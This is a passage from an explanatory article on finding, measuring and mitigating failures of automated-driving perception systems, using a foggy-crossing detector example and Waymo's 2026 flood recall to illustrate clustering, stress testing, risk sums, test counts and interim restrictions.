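3. It merges the most similar images into clusters, step by step, and stops where further splitting would hardly make the clusters tighter.
4. It repeats this for each layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.
5. Engineers look at a few images from each cluster and try to name what they share.

In the first step, a neuron $i$ receives relevance from the neurons $k$ in the next layer in proportion to its contribution $z_{ik}$:

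$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{z_{ik}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'k}} R_k$$

The fog team would have to adapt this, because when the detector misses a man, it draws no box to work backwards from. The team could start instead from the detector's score for "person" at the spot where he stood.

Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks, most of them for monitoring drivers. A network that estimates where the driver is looking had failed on 5,371 images, and HUDD sorted them into 16 clusters. Inspecting five images from each cluster would cover about 1.5 per cent of the failures. Some clusters revealed problems that more training images of the same kind would not fix. In one, the eyes were looking straight ahead, and the network had no output category for that. A team that saw only "wrong gaze direction" could easily have mistaken this gap in the specification for a lack of data.

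The researchers also checked whether the clusters matched plausible causes. They first listed values at which they expected errors, such as a gaze angle on the border between two categories. By their criteria, 13 of 15 clusters matched for the gaze network, 15 of 17 for a head-pose network and 8 of 14 for a drowsiness detector. This test shows that most clusters share a feature that engineers already suspected. It can't establish the claim in the paper's summary that HUDD identified all the distinct root causes. Some clusters may also mix images that have no clear cause in common.

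The Domino results suggest that a model's internals are most useful for grouping errors when the model has learned to rely on a misleading cue. In tests of trained models on photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that clustering by the classifier's own activations did nearly 15 points worse than clustering by general-purpose embeddings. The gap was much smaller when the model had learned to rely on such a cue, presumably because its activations then record it. The fog detector may never have learned to pick up faint outlines, in which case its internals may contain little to group by. HUDD uses relevance scores instead of raw activations, so the Domino results are only weak evidence about it.

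#### From clusters to rules

An engineer who looks at a HUDD cluster may notice that every head is turned left but miss that the light always comes from the same side. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a second tool, SEDE, which describes each cluster in terms of simulator settings. SEDE starts with varied simulated images that resemble the cluster, then searches for similar images on which the network fails and others on which it succeeds. Finally, an algorithm learns rules that separate the failures from the successes, such as "head turned more than 60 degrees and light from above 45 degrees".

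Cases the network handles correctly help to rule out features that the failures share only by chance. For example, a search for failures might produce only blue-eyed people with their heads turned, even though eye colour does not affect whether the network fails.

SEDE produced rules for 26 of 31 clusters from three networks. The researchers then generated 500 new images that fit each rule. For one head-pose network, accuracy on these images ranged from 6 to 80 per cent depending on the rule, compared with 87 per cent on random simulated images. Across the three networks, 25 of the 26 rules identified a region of significantly lower accuracy. In 20 of the clusters, several settings had unusually narrow ranges, which the researchers took as a sign that the failures require a combination of conditions. If they are right, interactions like the one between fog and distance are common.

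A rule can only include features that the simulator can vary. SEDE found no failing images for one cluster, possibly because the cause was jewellery, which the simulator couldn't draw. The study also covered only faces inside cars, because the researchers had no industrial case with road images.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

The methods so far test a network on one image at a time, but the danger depends on the whole approach to the crossing. *Adaptive stress testing* searches for dangerous sequences of events in simulation. A simulator can make almost any car crash, for instance by having oncoming traffic swerve into it at the last moment, so the method looks for the most likely way to fail.

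Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the general form. The team supplies a simulator, a set $E$ of failure states and a probability model of the *disturbances* $x_t$, which are the things outside the system's control. For the taxi, these could be changes in the fog, the pedestrian's movements and sensor noise. The search then looks for

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E$$

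This is the most probable series of disturbances that takes the simulation from its starting state to a failure. A reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances and learns from a reward with three parts:

- At each step it receives $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$, so improbable disturbances cost it more. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total measures how likely the whole path is.
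- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a large bonus.
- If the run ends safely, it pays a penalty equal to the *miss distance*, for example how far the car stopped from the man. This tells the program when it is getting closer to a failure.

The program doesn't need to know how the tested system works, so the system can be a neural network or ordinary software. Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18, with the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In some of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to react, so in one case the pilot began the recommended climb from below the other aircraft.

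The 18 per cent is not an estimate of risk, because the researchers started from encounters that were likely to end badly. For the other 82 per cent, they could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had failed to find one. The "most likely" path is also only as realistic as the model of disturbances. In several of the failures, a pilot manoeuvred against the instruction before obeying it, which pilots don't normally do. A team working on fog would get similarly odd results if it had a poor model of how pedestrians walk.

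Later work extended the method. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found more failures, and more likely ones, than the baseline methods did. The search in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) also uses situations that experts consider critical. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (Panda, 2026) describes a search of the same general type, which uses optimisation to find edge cases in simulated drone flights.

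Lee and colleagues also describe a version that runs an old and a new system side by side and rewards the search when only the new one fails. This would let the fog team look for regressions after an update.

Each search returns a single path, so the team still has to work out the region around it. Lee and colleagues grouped their near collisions by hand. The fog team could start a new sweep from each path, varying when the man steps out and the visibility at that moment.

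### Does a slice explain the failure?

Tools such as Domino and HUDD rely on people to look at a group of images and say what is wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested how well this works in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar tool called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. The students came up with 180 hypotheses about where the model did badly.

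The researchers then collected photographs that fitted each description, whether or not the model had got them right. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object. They found enough matching photographs to test 136 hypotheses. The share that were correct was 73 per cent for Domino, 49 per cent for PlaneSpot and 35 per cent for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant.

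When at least 15 of the 20 images in a slice fitted a student's description, the student's hypothesis was correct 60 per cent of the time, about the same as the 61 per cent for all slices from the two tools. Three students looked at each slice, and all three gave the same explanation for only a quarter of the slices.

This happens because these tools select for errors. Suppose the fog team's test set has 1,000 images of people with umbrellas and the detector misses 20 of them, the same 2 per cent as for everyone else. A tool might put those 20 into one slice. Every image in it would show an umbrella and a missed person, so an engineer would naturally conclude that umbrellas are a problem, and would need the other 980 images to see that they aren't.

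Engineers who know their own system may do better than fifteen students looking at everyday photographs. The 20-point threshold also wouldn't suit every hazard. The fog detector's miss rate is only 3 points higher in foggy test images than in clear ones, so by this standard "it does worse in fog" would count as wrong. But the check takes little effort compared with a misdirected repair. Johnson and colleagues also suggest that tools should look for images that contradict a hypothesis, since most existing tools retrieve the images most similar to those that support it.

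### Separating two possible causes

Even a correct hypothesis about where a model fails may not identify the cause. Eyuboglu and colleagues mention models for detecting collapsed lungs that learned to look for chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. These models often fail on patients without a drain, but such patients might also tend to have smaller collapses, which are harder to see. Either explanation would produce errors in the same slice, "collapsed lung, no drain". A team can test whether the model relies on the drain by editing it out of an X-ray, leaving the lung unchanged, and checking whether the model's answer changes.

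In a changed-input experiment, the team alters one suspected cause and keeps everything else the same. A sweep already does this for the conditions it varies. Slices and clusters only show which conditions occur together.

Suppose a slice in the fog team's data contains mostly people in dark coats at dawn. In this city, commuters in dark coats walk to work early and people in brighter clothes come out later, so the recordings can't show whether the coat or the dim light is to blame. The team takes 1,000 foggy recordings and makes four versions of each, changing only the colour of the coat and the light. With invented results, the detector misses:

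| | Daylight | Dawn light |
|---|---|---|
| **Bright coat** | 3% | 4% |
| **Dark coat** | 11% | 12% |

The original recordings mostly covered the top left and bottom right of this table, and the difference between those two cells fits both explanations. The two new combinations show that the coat accounts for most of it, since changing the light adds one point and changing the coat adds eight. Stopping the cars at dawn would therefore do little good, and collecting more recordings at dawn would help little unless they happened to include more dark coats. If each change had mattered little alone but the two together had raised the rate sharply, the team would have found another interaction.

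Because each recording appears in all four versions, the team can also compare the versions of each recording. In daylight, it might find 85 recordings in which the detector misses the person only in the dark coat and 5 in which it misses them only in the bright one. Factors such as the street or the person's height can't explain this gap, because they are the same in both versions.

The editing could still be causing the misses, because software that recolours a coat may blur its edges, and the detector may react to the blur. To check, the team can run the software on some coats but keep their original colour. If the editing is harmless, the miss rate should stay the same. The team can also avoid editing by asking one person to walk the same route on a closed track in two coats of different colours.

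The same method can show which part of the software is responsible. Engineers replay the foggy scene in simulation and insert the correct box around the man. If the car now brakes, the missing box was the reason it hadn't. If it still doesn't brake, something after the detector is also at fault. Neither result explains why the detector misses dark coats.

The team can now replace the vague trigger in its record with a specific range of conditions. At 40 km/h, the detector misses too many people in dark coats once visibility falls below somewhere between 100 and 150 metres. From 30 metres away, it misses 2 per cent of them when visibility is 150 metres and 6 per cent when it is 100 metres. Until someone tests the values in between, the team should treat 150 metres as the boundary. The record should also list the conditions that nobody varied, such as rain or street lighting, because the boundary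 may move when they change.

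## How large is the risk, and how much testing shows that it has shrunk?

The fog team now knows roughly where its detector fails, but not how much harm these failures would cause or whether a repair has made the car safer. The number of known-unsafe scenarios is a poor guide to danger, so the team has to measure the risk they pose. *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment* (Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, 2023) recommends judging vehicles by residual risk, partly because most people already understand the concept.

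### Adding up the risk

The risk from all known scenarios is a sum:

$$R = \sum_s E_s \times P(B \mid s) \times P(H \mid B, s)$$

$R$ is the expected number of harmful events per hour of driving, and each scenario $s$ adds the product of three factors:

- **Exposure**, $E_s$, is the number of times per hour that the system meets the scenario. Teams estimate it by counting encounters in fleet recordings.
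- **The probability of hazardous behaviour**, $P(B \mid s)$, is the share of encounters in which the system behaves hazardously. It comes from track tests, simulations or replayed recordings.
- **The probability of harm**, $P(H \mid B, s)$, is the share of those failures that injure someone. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind BMW's first "eyes-off" driving system, and split this factor in two. They take the chance of a collision from simulations or simple formulas, and the chance that a collision injures someone from accident statistics and crash simulations.

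Suppose the taxi company's recordings show that a car meets a person in a dark coat on a crossing in thick fog 2 times per 1,000 hours. The car fails to brake in time in 5 per cent of these encounters, where each encounter is a whole approach rather than a single image. Hazardous events therefore occur at a rate of 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 per hour of driving, or one every 10,000 hours. A fleet of 200 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have one such event every five days on average. If a quarter of these events injure someone, this scenario adds 0.000025 injuries per hour of driving to the total.

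The sum counts a bruise and a death equally, so Werling and colleagues calculate separate totals for all injuries, for severe or fatal ones, and for deaths. For hazards that can occur at any moment, such as drifting out of a lane, they adapt the formula by multiplying the share of driving time spent in the scenario by the number of failures per hour in it.

In *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021) worked through the whole calculation for an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. They counted how often three kinds of scenario occurred in 63 hours of recordings from 20 drivers on one route, then simulated the system in thousands of variations of each. To estimate injuries from the simulated crashes, they used a curve that other researchers had fitted to 1,406 rear-end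 collisions. The last column below shows their exposure multiplied by their injury probability without a driver ready to take over.

| Scenario | Encounters per hour | Moderate or worse injuries per million hours, driver as back-up | The same, no back-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 20.6 | 5.7 | 230 |
| Another car cuts in | 4.7 | 17.5 | about 18 |
| Approaching a slower car | 4.6 | 0.0008 | 98 |

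Cars braking ahead were more than four times as common as cut-ins, but with a driver as back-up they carried only a third of the risk. The simulated driver could usually recover when the car ahead braked, but almost never after a cut-in. Without the driver, cut-ins were the smallest of the three risks. A taxi company that ranks its known weaknesses while safety drivers are on board may therefore get the wrong ranking for its driverless service. The figures are rough because the models of the car and driver were simple. The standard error for approaching a slower car with a back-up driver was almost as large as the estimate.

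The study also added triggering conditions. Weak braking, as on a slippery road, made the risk from a car braking ahead about 50 times higher. This figure doesn't account for how often roads are slippery. If they are slippery for one hour in a hundred, and cars ahead brake equally often in those hours, slippery roads add about half as much risk as normal driving. This estimate assumes that braking ahead is independent of road conditions, and De Gelder and colleagues warn that this kind of assumption is hard to justify.

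ISO 21448 has its own worked example, which goes in the opposite direction. It starts with an acceptable rate of harm and divides by several probabilities to get a tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour. Putze and colleagues criticise it for considering only one hazardous behaviour, when several can lead to the same injury. Ice falling from a truck, for instance, can hit a car that follows too closely or one that swerves badly. They propose an upper bound that adds up every known route to a harm $H$:

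$$P(H) \le \sum_{T,B,E} P(T)\,P(B \mid T)\,P(E \mid B,T)\,P(H \mid E,B,T)$$

Here $T$ is a triggering condition, $B$ a hazardous behaviour and $E$ a hazardous event. The sum is an upper bound because an accident that involves two routes can be counted twice. Each probability depends on everything before it in the chain, and the ISO example omits some of these dependencies.

Putze and colleagues' most practical objection is that the probabilities ISO's example assumes are "known from field data" depend on the system. A car that operates only in traffic jams will have a truck in front of it more often than other cars, and a taxi's route planner determines how many crossings the taxi meets. The fog team therefore can't use an exposure estimate from another company's fleet, or from its own fleet before a change of routes, without checking that it applies.

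### How many clean tests are enough?

After retraining the detector, the team wants to show that the car now fails in fewer than 1 per cent of encounters. It stages approaches on a test track, and the car stops in time on every run. A short calculation gives the number of runs the team needs.

If the true failure rate is $p$, the car passes one test with probability $1-p$ and $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. The team chooses a small number $\alpha$, the largest chance it will accept of a bad car passing by luck, and requires

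$$(1-p)^n \le \alpha$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) \le \ln \alpha$. Since $\ln(1-p)$ is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, which corresponds to 95 per cent confidence, and the same exposure of 2 encounters per 1,000 hours, the results are:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Upper bound on hazardous events |
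|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | one in 10,000 hours |
| 1% | 299 | one in 50,000 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | one in 500,000 hours |

If all 299 tests pass, the team can put the event rate at no more than 0.00002 per hour, down from an estimated 0.0001. Each tenfold reduction in that limit takes about ten times as many passing tests. The team still has to decide whether one event in 50,000 hours is acceptable.

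The 95 per cent confidence level means that a car that fails in 1 per cent of encounters would pass all 299 runs only about one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent probability that the car's failure rate is below 1 per cent. To estimate the failure rate, Werling and colleagues use $(f+1)/(n+2)$, where $f$ is the number of failures and $n$ is the number of tests. For 299 tests without a failure, this gives 0.33 per cent. This is the average of the possible failure rates, weighted by how probable each is after the tests, if all rates were equally likely beforehand. Two teams with the same test results may therefore quote different figures, 0.33 per cent as an estimate or 1 per cent as an upper limit.

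ISO gives a similar formula for ordinary driving, in which the required failure-free distance or time is $-\ln(\alpha)$ divided by the rate to rule out. (The standard uses $\alpha$ for the confidence itself, so its version looks different.) Ruling out 0.00002 events per hour takes about 150,000 hours. In that time a car would meet the foggy crossing about 300 times, the same number as in the track test, so the track's only advantage is that the team doesn't have to wait for those encounters.

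The driving required also depends on the confidence level, and more than quadruples when that level rises from 67 to 99 per cent. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, ISO's example uses 67 per cent and the standard sets no minimum.

The hourly bound also depends on the exposure, which is itself an estimate. Suppose the figure of 2 per 1,000 hours comes from 8 encounters in 4,000 hours. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could be as high as 3.6 per 1,000 hours. Multiplying the two upper bounds gives 0.000036 hazardous events per hour, or one in about 28,000 hours. The confidence that both bounds hold is at least $1-(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)$, here 90 per cent. This calculation assumes that encounters occur independently at a constant rate, but de Gelder and colleagues found that none of their three scenarios did. Fog comes in spells, so all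 8 encounters might have happened on two mornings.

#### When a test fails

If the car fails on run 250, the team can't make up for it by adding another hundred runs. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* explains that extending the test gives a bad car another chance to pass by luck. Under the zero-failure rule, the team has to modify the car and start again. The team could instead decide in advance to tolerate one failure, but it would then need 473 runs to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent. Sequential tests let a team evaluate results as they come in, but they don't usually lower the minimum number of runs.

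The zero-failure rule can reject a good car. A car that fails in only 0.1 per cent of encounters, a tenth of the permitted rate, still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. Repeated attempts can also let a bad car pass. If the modifications between attempts don't lower the failure rate, a car that fails in 1 per cent of encounters has about a 40 per cent chance of passing within ten attempts. The team should therefore record how many attempts came before the successful one.

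### What can make 299 tests worth fewer

The formula assumes independent tests. Replaying one recording 299 times through the same software counts as a single test. Even 299 different runs aren't independent if they took place on only ten foggy mornings, because runs on the same morning share the same fog, light and track. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of tests by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of runs per morning and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on the same morning. With 30 runs per morning and a correlation of 0.3, the 299 tests count as about 31. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 9 per cent, which is higher than the 5 per cent the team started with.

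The tests also have to be representative, meaning that each condition is as common in the tests as on the road. Burton (2022) points out in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that nobody can fully know the distribution of inputs in a complex environment, so a measured failure rate is only a proxy for the real one. Suppose 80 per cent of the team's encounters are in moderate fog, where the car fails 0.2 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent are in very thick fog, where it fails 6 per cent of the time. The overall failure rate is 1.36 per cent. If the track's fog machine can produce only moderate fog, the car will pass all 299 tests more than half the time.

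Werling and colleagues deal with this by learning the distribution of conditions from fleet data and randomly drawing the conditions for each track test from it. In their example, engineers re-enact a rare scenario 1,000 times this way. But a track still simplifies the surroundings, and engineers can't produce natural fog on demand.

Every factor has to use the same **scenario boundary**. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* uses a British taxonomy that defines heavy snow as visibility of up to 500 metres. Suppose the fog team uses the same limit. It might find 20 encounters per 1,000 hours, of which only the 2 in thick fog can lead to failures. The failure rate drops from 5 to 0.5 per cent, but the risk is still 0.0001 per hour because exposure has risen tenfold. Combining the exposure for thick fog with the failure rate for all fog would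 give a risk ten times too low.

A wide boundary also makes testing less efficient. With 20 encounters per 1,000 hours, 299 tests without a failure only support an upper limit of 0.0002 failures per hour, twice the original estimate. But a boundary that is too narrow leaves out failures just beyond it. Testing at 100 and 150 metres shows what happens at 125 only if the car's behaviour changes smoothly between those distances, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* cites work showing that it doesn't always.

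Finally, the team needs **held-out tests**, cases that played no part in making the fix. If engineers trained the new detector on recordings where the old one missed people, a pass on those recordings may only show that it has memorised them. Werling and colleagues recommend keeping validation data separate and restricting developers' access to it, so that it can't influence their decisions even indirectly. For the fog team, this means setting aside whole mornings, because splitting the images at random would put almost identical frames in both the training and test sets.

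Held-out versions of known failures are a narrower check than the 299 tests. Suppose the team has 60 recorded misses, trains on 40 and sets aside 20. If the new version passes all 20, the repair probably works beyond the training examples. But 20 passes can't rule out a failure rate below about 14 per cent. And because the old version got all of these cases wrong, they can't show whether the new version fails on cases the old one got right. Once the engineers have studied a held-out failure and adjusted the system to pass it, the case becomes development data and the team needs a new one.

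### Can the tests run in a simulator?

A simulator can run 2,995 approaches overnight, but the result is useful only if the simulated car fails when the real one would. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* argues that models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles are still too inaccurate to replace road driving completely, and that small errors in these models can grow as they pass through the system. De Gelder and colleagues had already called for more research on checking simulators and suggested track tests as a way to do it.

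The fog team can make that check part of the calculation. Let $q$ be the share of real failures that also appear as failures when engineers rebuild the same situation in the simulator. The simulated failure rate is then at least $q$ times the real one, so

$$p_{\text{real}} \le \frac{p_{\text{sim}}}{q}$$

Suppose the team rebuilds 20 real failures and the simulated car fails in 12. The best estimate of $q$ is 60 per cent, but with so few cases it could be as low as 39 per cent. At 39 per cent, 299 simulated runs without a failure limit the real failure rate to about 2.6 per cent instead of 1 per cent, with a combined confidence of at least 90 per cent.

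This correction probably understates the risk from a repaired car. The team measured $q$ on the old version's failures, and the repair may have removed exactly those that the simulator reproduces well. If the simulator can't draw moisture on a lens, for instance, retraining on simulated images won't fix failures caused by moisture, and simulated tests won't find them. The team therefore needs some track or road tests of the new version as well.

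Replaying real recordings avoids the problem of artificial images and is common when only the software has changed. It is less reliable after a hardware change, because a camera with a different resolution or mounting position would have recorded different images.

### Measuring failures that are very rare

Even a good simulator wastes most of its runs if failures are rare. *Importance sampling* concentrates on the conditions in which failures are likely, then corrects for having done so. If condition $x$ has probability $f(x)$ on the road and the team draws it with probability $g(x)$, each failure counts with weight $f(x)/g(x)$:

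$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(x_j)\,\frac{f(x_j)}{g(x_j)}$$

$R(x_j)$ is 1 if run $j$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 1 per cent of the encounters are in very thick fog. The team simulates 1,000 runs, drawing very thick fog half the time. Each failure in very thick fog has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each failure in thinner fog has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The car fails 40 times in very thick fog and never in thinner fog, so the estimated failure rate is 40 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.08 per cent. Without the weights, the estimate would be 4 per cent, which is fifty times too high. With ordinary sampling, the team would need about 50,000 runs to see 40 failures, and 1,000 runs would show no failures almost half the time.

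The method depends on a good guess about where failures occur. If the car had also failed once in thinner fog, that one failure would have added 1.98 to the weighted sum of 0.8 and more than tripled the estimate. To reduce the guesswork, De Gelder and colleagues first run 10,000 ordinary simulations, rank them by how close the car came to a collision, and use the 200 closest to decide where to sample more. Their formula for $g$ never gives any condition zero probability, so every failure has some chance of being sampled. The weights also carry over any error in $f$, so importance sampling can't correct for poor data on how common thick fog is.

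In principle, a company could do the same on the road by sending cars to its foggiest streets. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* found no published work that combines importance sampling with road testing. A route has too many properties to describe easily, and a street where the car often fails may not be causing the failures. The paper describes extreme value analysis, which uses the distribution of near misses to estimate how often collisions would occur, as more promising. In earlier studies, this method needed much less driving to produce estimates consistent with accident statistics, but the estimates depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness to a collision.

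Teams can also reduce testing by measuring components separately. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a lidar and a radar) detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors fail 0, 1 and 2 times. Werling and colleagues treat these failures as independent and calculate that the whole system fails about once in 90,000 encounters. Showing this by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 stops without a failure, or a hundred times as much data.

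Fog can impair a camera and a lidar at the same time, so their failures may not be independent. If fog causes both to fail in just 1 encounter in 10,000, the system fails at least that often, about nine times the calculated rate. Werling and colleagues recommend splitting the data by any such common cause. For the taxi, that means estimating each sensor's failure rate separately in fog and in clear weather, which requires enough foggy encounters to measure the rate in fog.

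## What can be done before the model itself is fixed?

The fog team knows its detector misses too many people in dark coats once visibility drops below about 150 metres. Retraining the detector and testing the new version could take months. Clause 8 of ISO 21448 covers changes that reduce a known risk, many of which don't need a new model. ISO sorts these changes into four groups: modifying the system, restricting its function, handing authority to a person, and addressing reasonably foreseeable misuse.

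Each change also requires the team to repeat earlier work. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) summarise a process in which, if the system's response to a triggering condition is unacceptable, the team modifies the function, updates the requirements and verifies the system again. Interim remedies need this process as much as lasting ones, because they can create new hazards.

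### Modifying the system around the model

The simplest modification for the fog team is to make the car drive more slowly in fog. With the braking assumed in the team's sweep, a car at 25 km/h stops within about 10 metres. Even in the thickest fog tested in that sweep, the detector's miss rate at 15 metres was within the accepted limit. Slowing down therefore avoids most of the mapped failure region without changing the detector. However, trips take longer, and a slow car in fog is more likely to be hit from behind.

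The team could also change how the car combines its sensors. If the taxi brakes only when two of its three sensors report a person, as in Werling and colleagues' example, it could instead brake when any one of them does. In this invented example, each sensor misses a person in 2 per cent of foggy approaches and reports a nonexistent person at 0.1 per cent of empty crossings. If the errors are independent, the two rules compare as follows:

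| The car brakes when | It misses a person | It brakes for nobody |
|---|---|---|
| at least two sensors report a person | 0.12% of approaches | 0.0003% of empty crossings |
| any sensor reports a person | 0.0008% of approaches | 0.3% of empty crossings |

The car would miss about 150 times fewer people but brake when nobody is there 1,000 times as often, or about once a day if it passes 300 empty crossings a day. The real benefit would be smaller because the sensors can fail together in fog. The team could limit the needless braking by using the new rule only in fog, but the car would then need a reliable way to detect fog.

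### Restricting the function: the flooded road

Teams can restrict the operational design domain (ODD) to exclude conditions in which the system fails. The best-documented recent example comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The flood washed it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt. High water in the city had caught another Waymo about two weeks earlier, as Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date* reported, so the company may have had some warning.

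Waymo described its interim remedy in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places with an elevated risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system. By then every car had received the interim remedy, and Waymo had no customers to notify because it owns all the vehicles.

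Waymo left the report's cause field blank. It said only that, on higher-speed roads, the car may slow without stopping when it detects a lane that may be impassable. In this case the car had detected the water, so the immediate problem was its response. A team that heard only "car drives into flood" might have collected pictures of floods, which could have left that response unchanged.

NHTSA replied on 11 May that the final remedy was still under development and required an amended report describing it (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). Waymo said it was working on additional software safeguards, according to Traffic Technology Today.

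#### Why the cause can wait but the trigger can't

Of the three factors in the risk formula, a restriction reduces only the exposure. If it prevents a share $c$ of the dangerous encounters, the remaining risk from a scenario is

$$(1-c)\,E_s \times P(B \mid s) \times P(H \mid B, s)$$

The team can cut this risk without knowing how often the car fails, or whether it failed to see the water, misjudged its depth or planned badly. If the restriction prevents 90 per cent of encounters with flooded roads, and the remaining ones are no more dangerous on average than those it prevents, the risk falls by at least 90 per cent. Waymo could act within a day because it didn't need to find the cause first.

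But the company has to know which roads will flood, and when. Water on the road triggers the problem, but a weather rule reacts to signs that water may be coming. Suppose a fleet would otherwise encounter 100 flooded roads a year. Weather alerts arrive in time for 80 of them, and maps of flood-prone places exclude half of the other 20, leaving 10. In a city where floods rise faster, alerts might arrive in time for only 50. With maps of the same quality, 25 flooded roads would remain, so the risk would be two and a half times as high with the same car.

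Something similar happened in Atlanta on 20 May, a month after the first restrictions, when an empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded road. More than two inches of rain fell that day, mostly during the rush hour. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood alert. Waymo told the local newspaper, the AJC, that such alerts are only one input to its weather monitoring (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). A rule based only on rain would miss flooding with another cause, such as a burst water main. The newspaper asked how a car would respond to such flooding and got no answer.

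Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was riding in another Waymo that day. Her car got stuck three times, and a 20-minute trip took two and a half hours. At one point it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, AJC reported. The San Antonio car had slowed down, so Knudsen's car may have failed to recognise the water. If so, Waymo had two functional insufficiencies with the same trigger, and a better forecast would have protected against both. The recall covered only higher-speed roads, and it isn't clear whether these streets were included.

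Waymo said only one car in Atlanta needed recovery and "a handful" of others were briefly held up, according to AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). These counts can't show how well the restrictions worked, because nobody outside the company knows how many flooded roads the cars avoided.

#### What the restriction cost, and whether a fix arrived

Waymo responded to the storms by restricting service more widely. On 21 May it halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already closed San Antonio in April, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. By 25 May it had suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Waymo also restricted its freeway service that year. People disagree about when one weakness justifies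 stopping a whole service.

Waymo resumed pick-ups in San Antonio in mid-September after a pause of almost five months, Karlis reported in *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers* (2026). By then, Waymo had updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust routes, and had made its alerts react faster to changing weather, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). On 14 October, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in the city could book a ride.

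It is unclear whether the September software is the final remedy the recall requires. The changes fit the defect, but Waymo doesn't appear to have published an amended recall report, and its descriptions of the changes include no test results. Outsiders can't tell whether the cars now stop reliably for deep water or mostly stay away from it.

### Handing authority to a person

When a car has low confidence in a decision, it can pass that decision to a person. In Atlanta, Knudsen's car tried to pull over for safety but drove into a flooded church car park, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out manually.

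This works less well when many cars need help at once. During a power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars had to cross junctions where the traffic lights were dark. They treat such a junction as a four-way stop but occasionally request a "confirmation check" first. Waymo said its cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025), but some cars froze and caused traffic jams.

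A queue can form when many cars need help at once. Suppose 200 taxis each ask for help twice an hour, and each request takes a minute. Twenty assistants can answer 1,200 requests an hour, three times as many as they receive. If each car asks ten times an hour during a storm, the total rises to 2,000. The backlog then grows by 800 requests an hour, and after half an hour a car that asks for help has to wait 20 minutes. The company could hire more assistants, but they would have little to do on ordinary days.

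A remote assistant can also give a wrong answer, as one did at a stopped school bus. ISO 21448 covers remote operation and assistance when they can lead to hazards, so the team has to analyse the assistant's view of the scene and possible mistakes as well as the car's.

When a car can hand control to a driver, the main constraint is time. At 60 km/h the car covers 83 metres in five seconds. If it hands over when the detector loses a pedestrian 60 metres ahead, a driver who needs five seconds to look up and understand the scene will react too late. The car has to hand over when it enters the fog, which again requires knowing that fog is the trigger. Even then, handing over helps only if the driver can see better than the camera.

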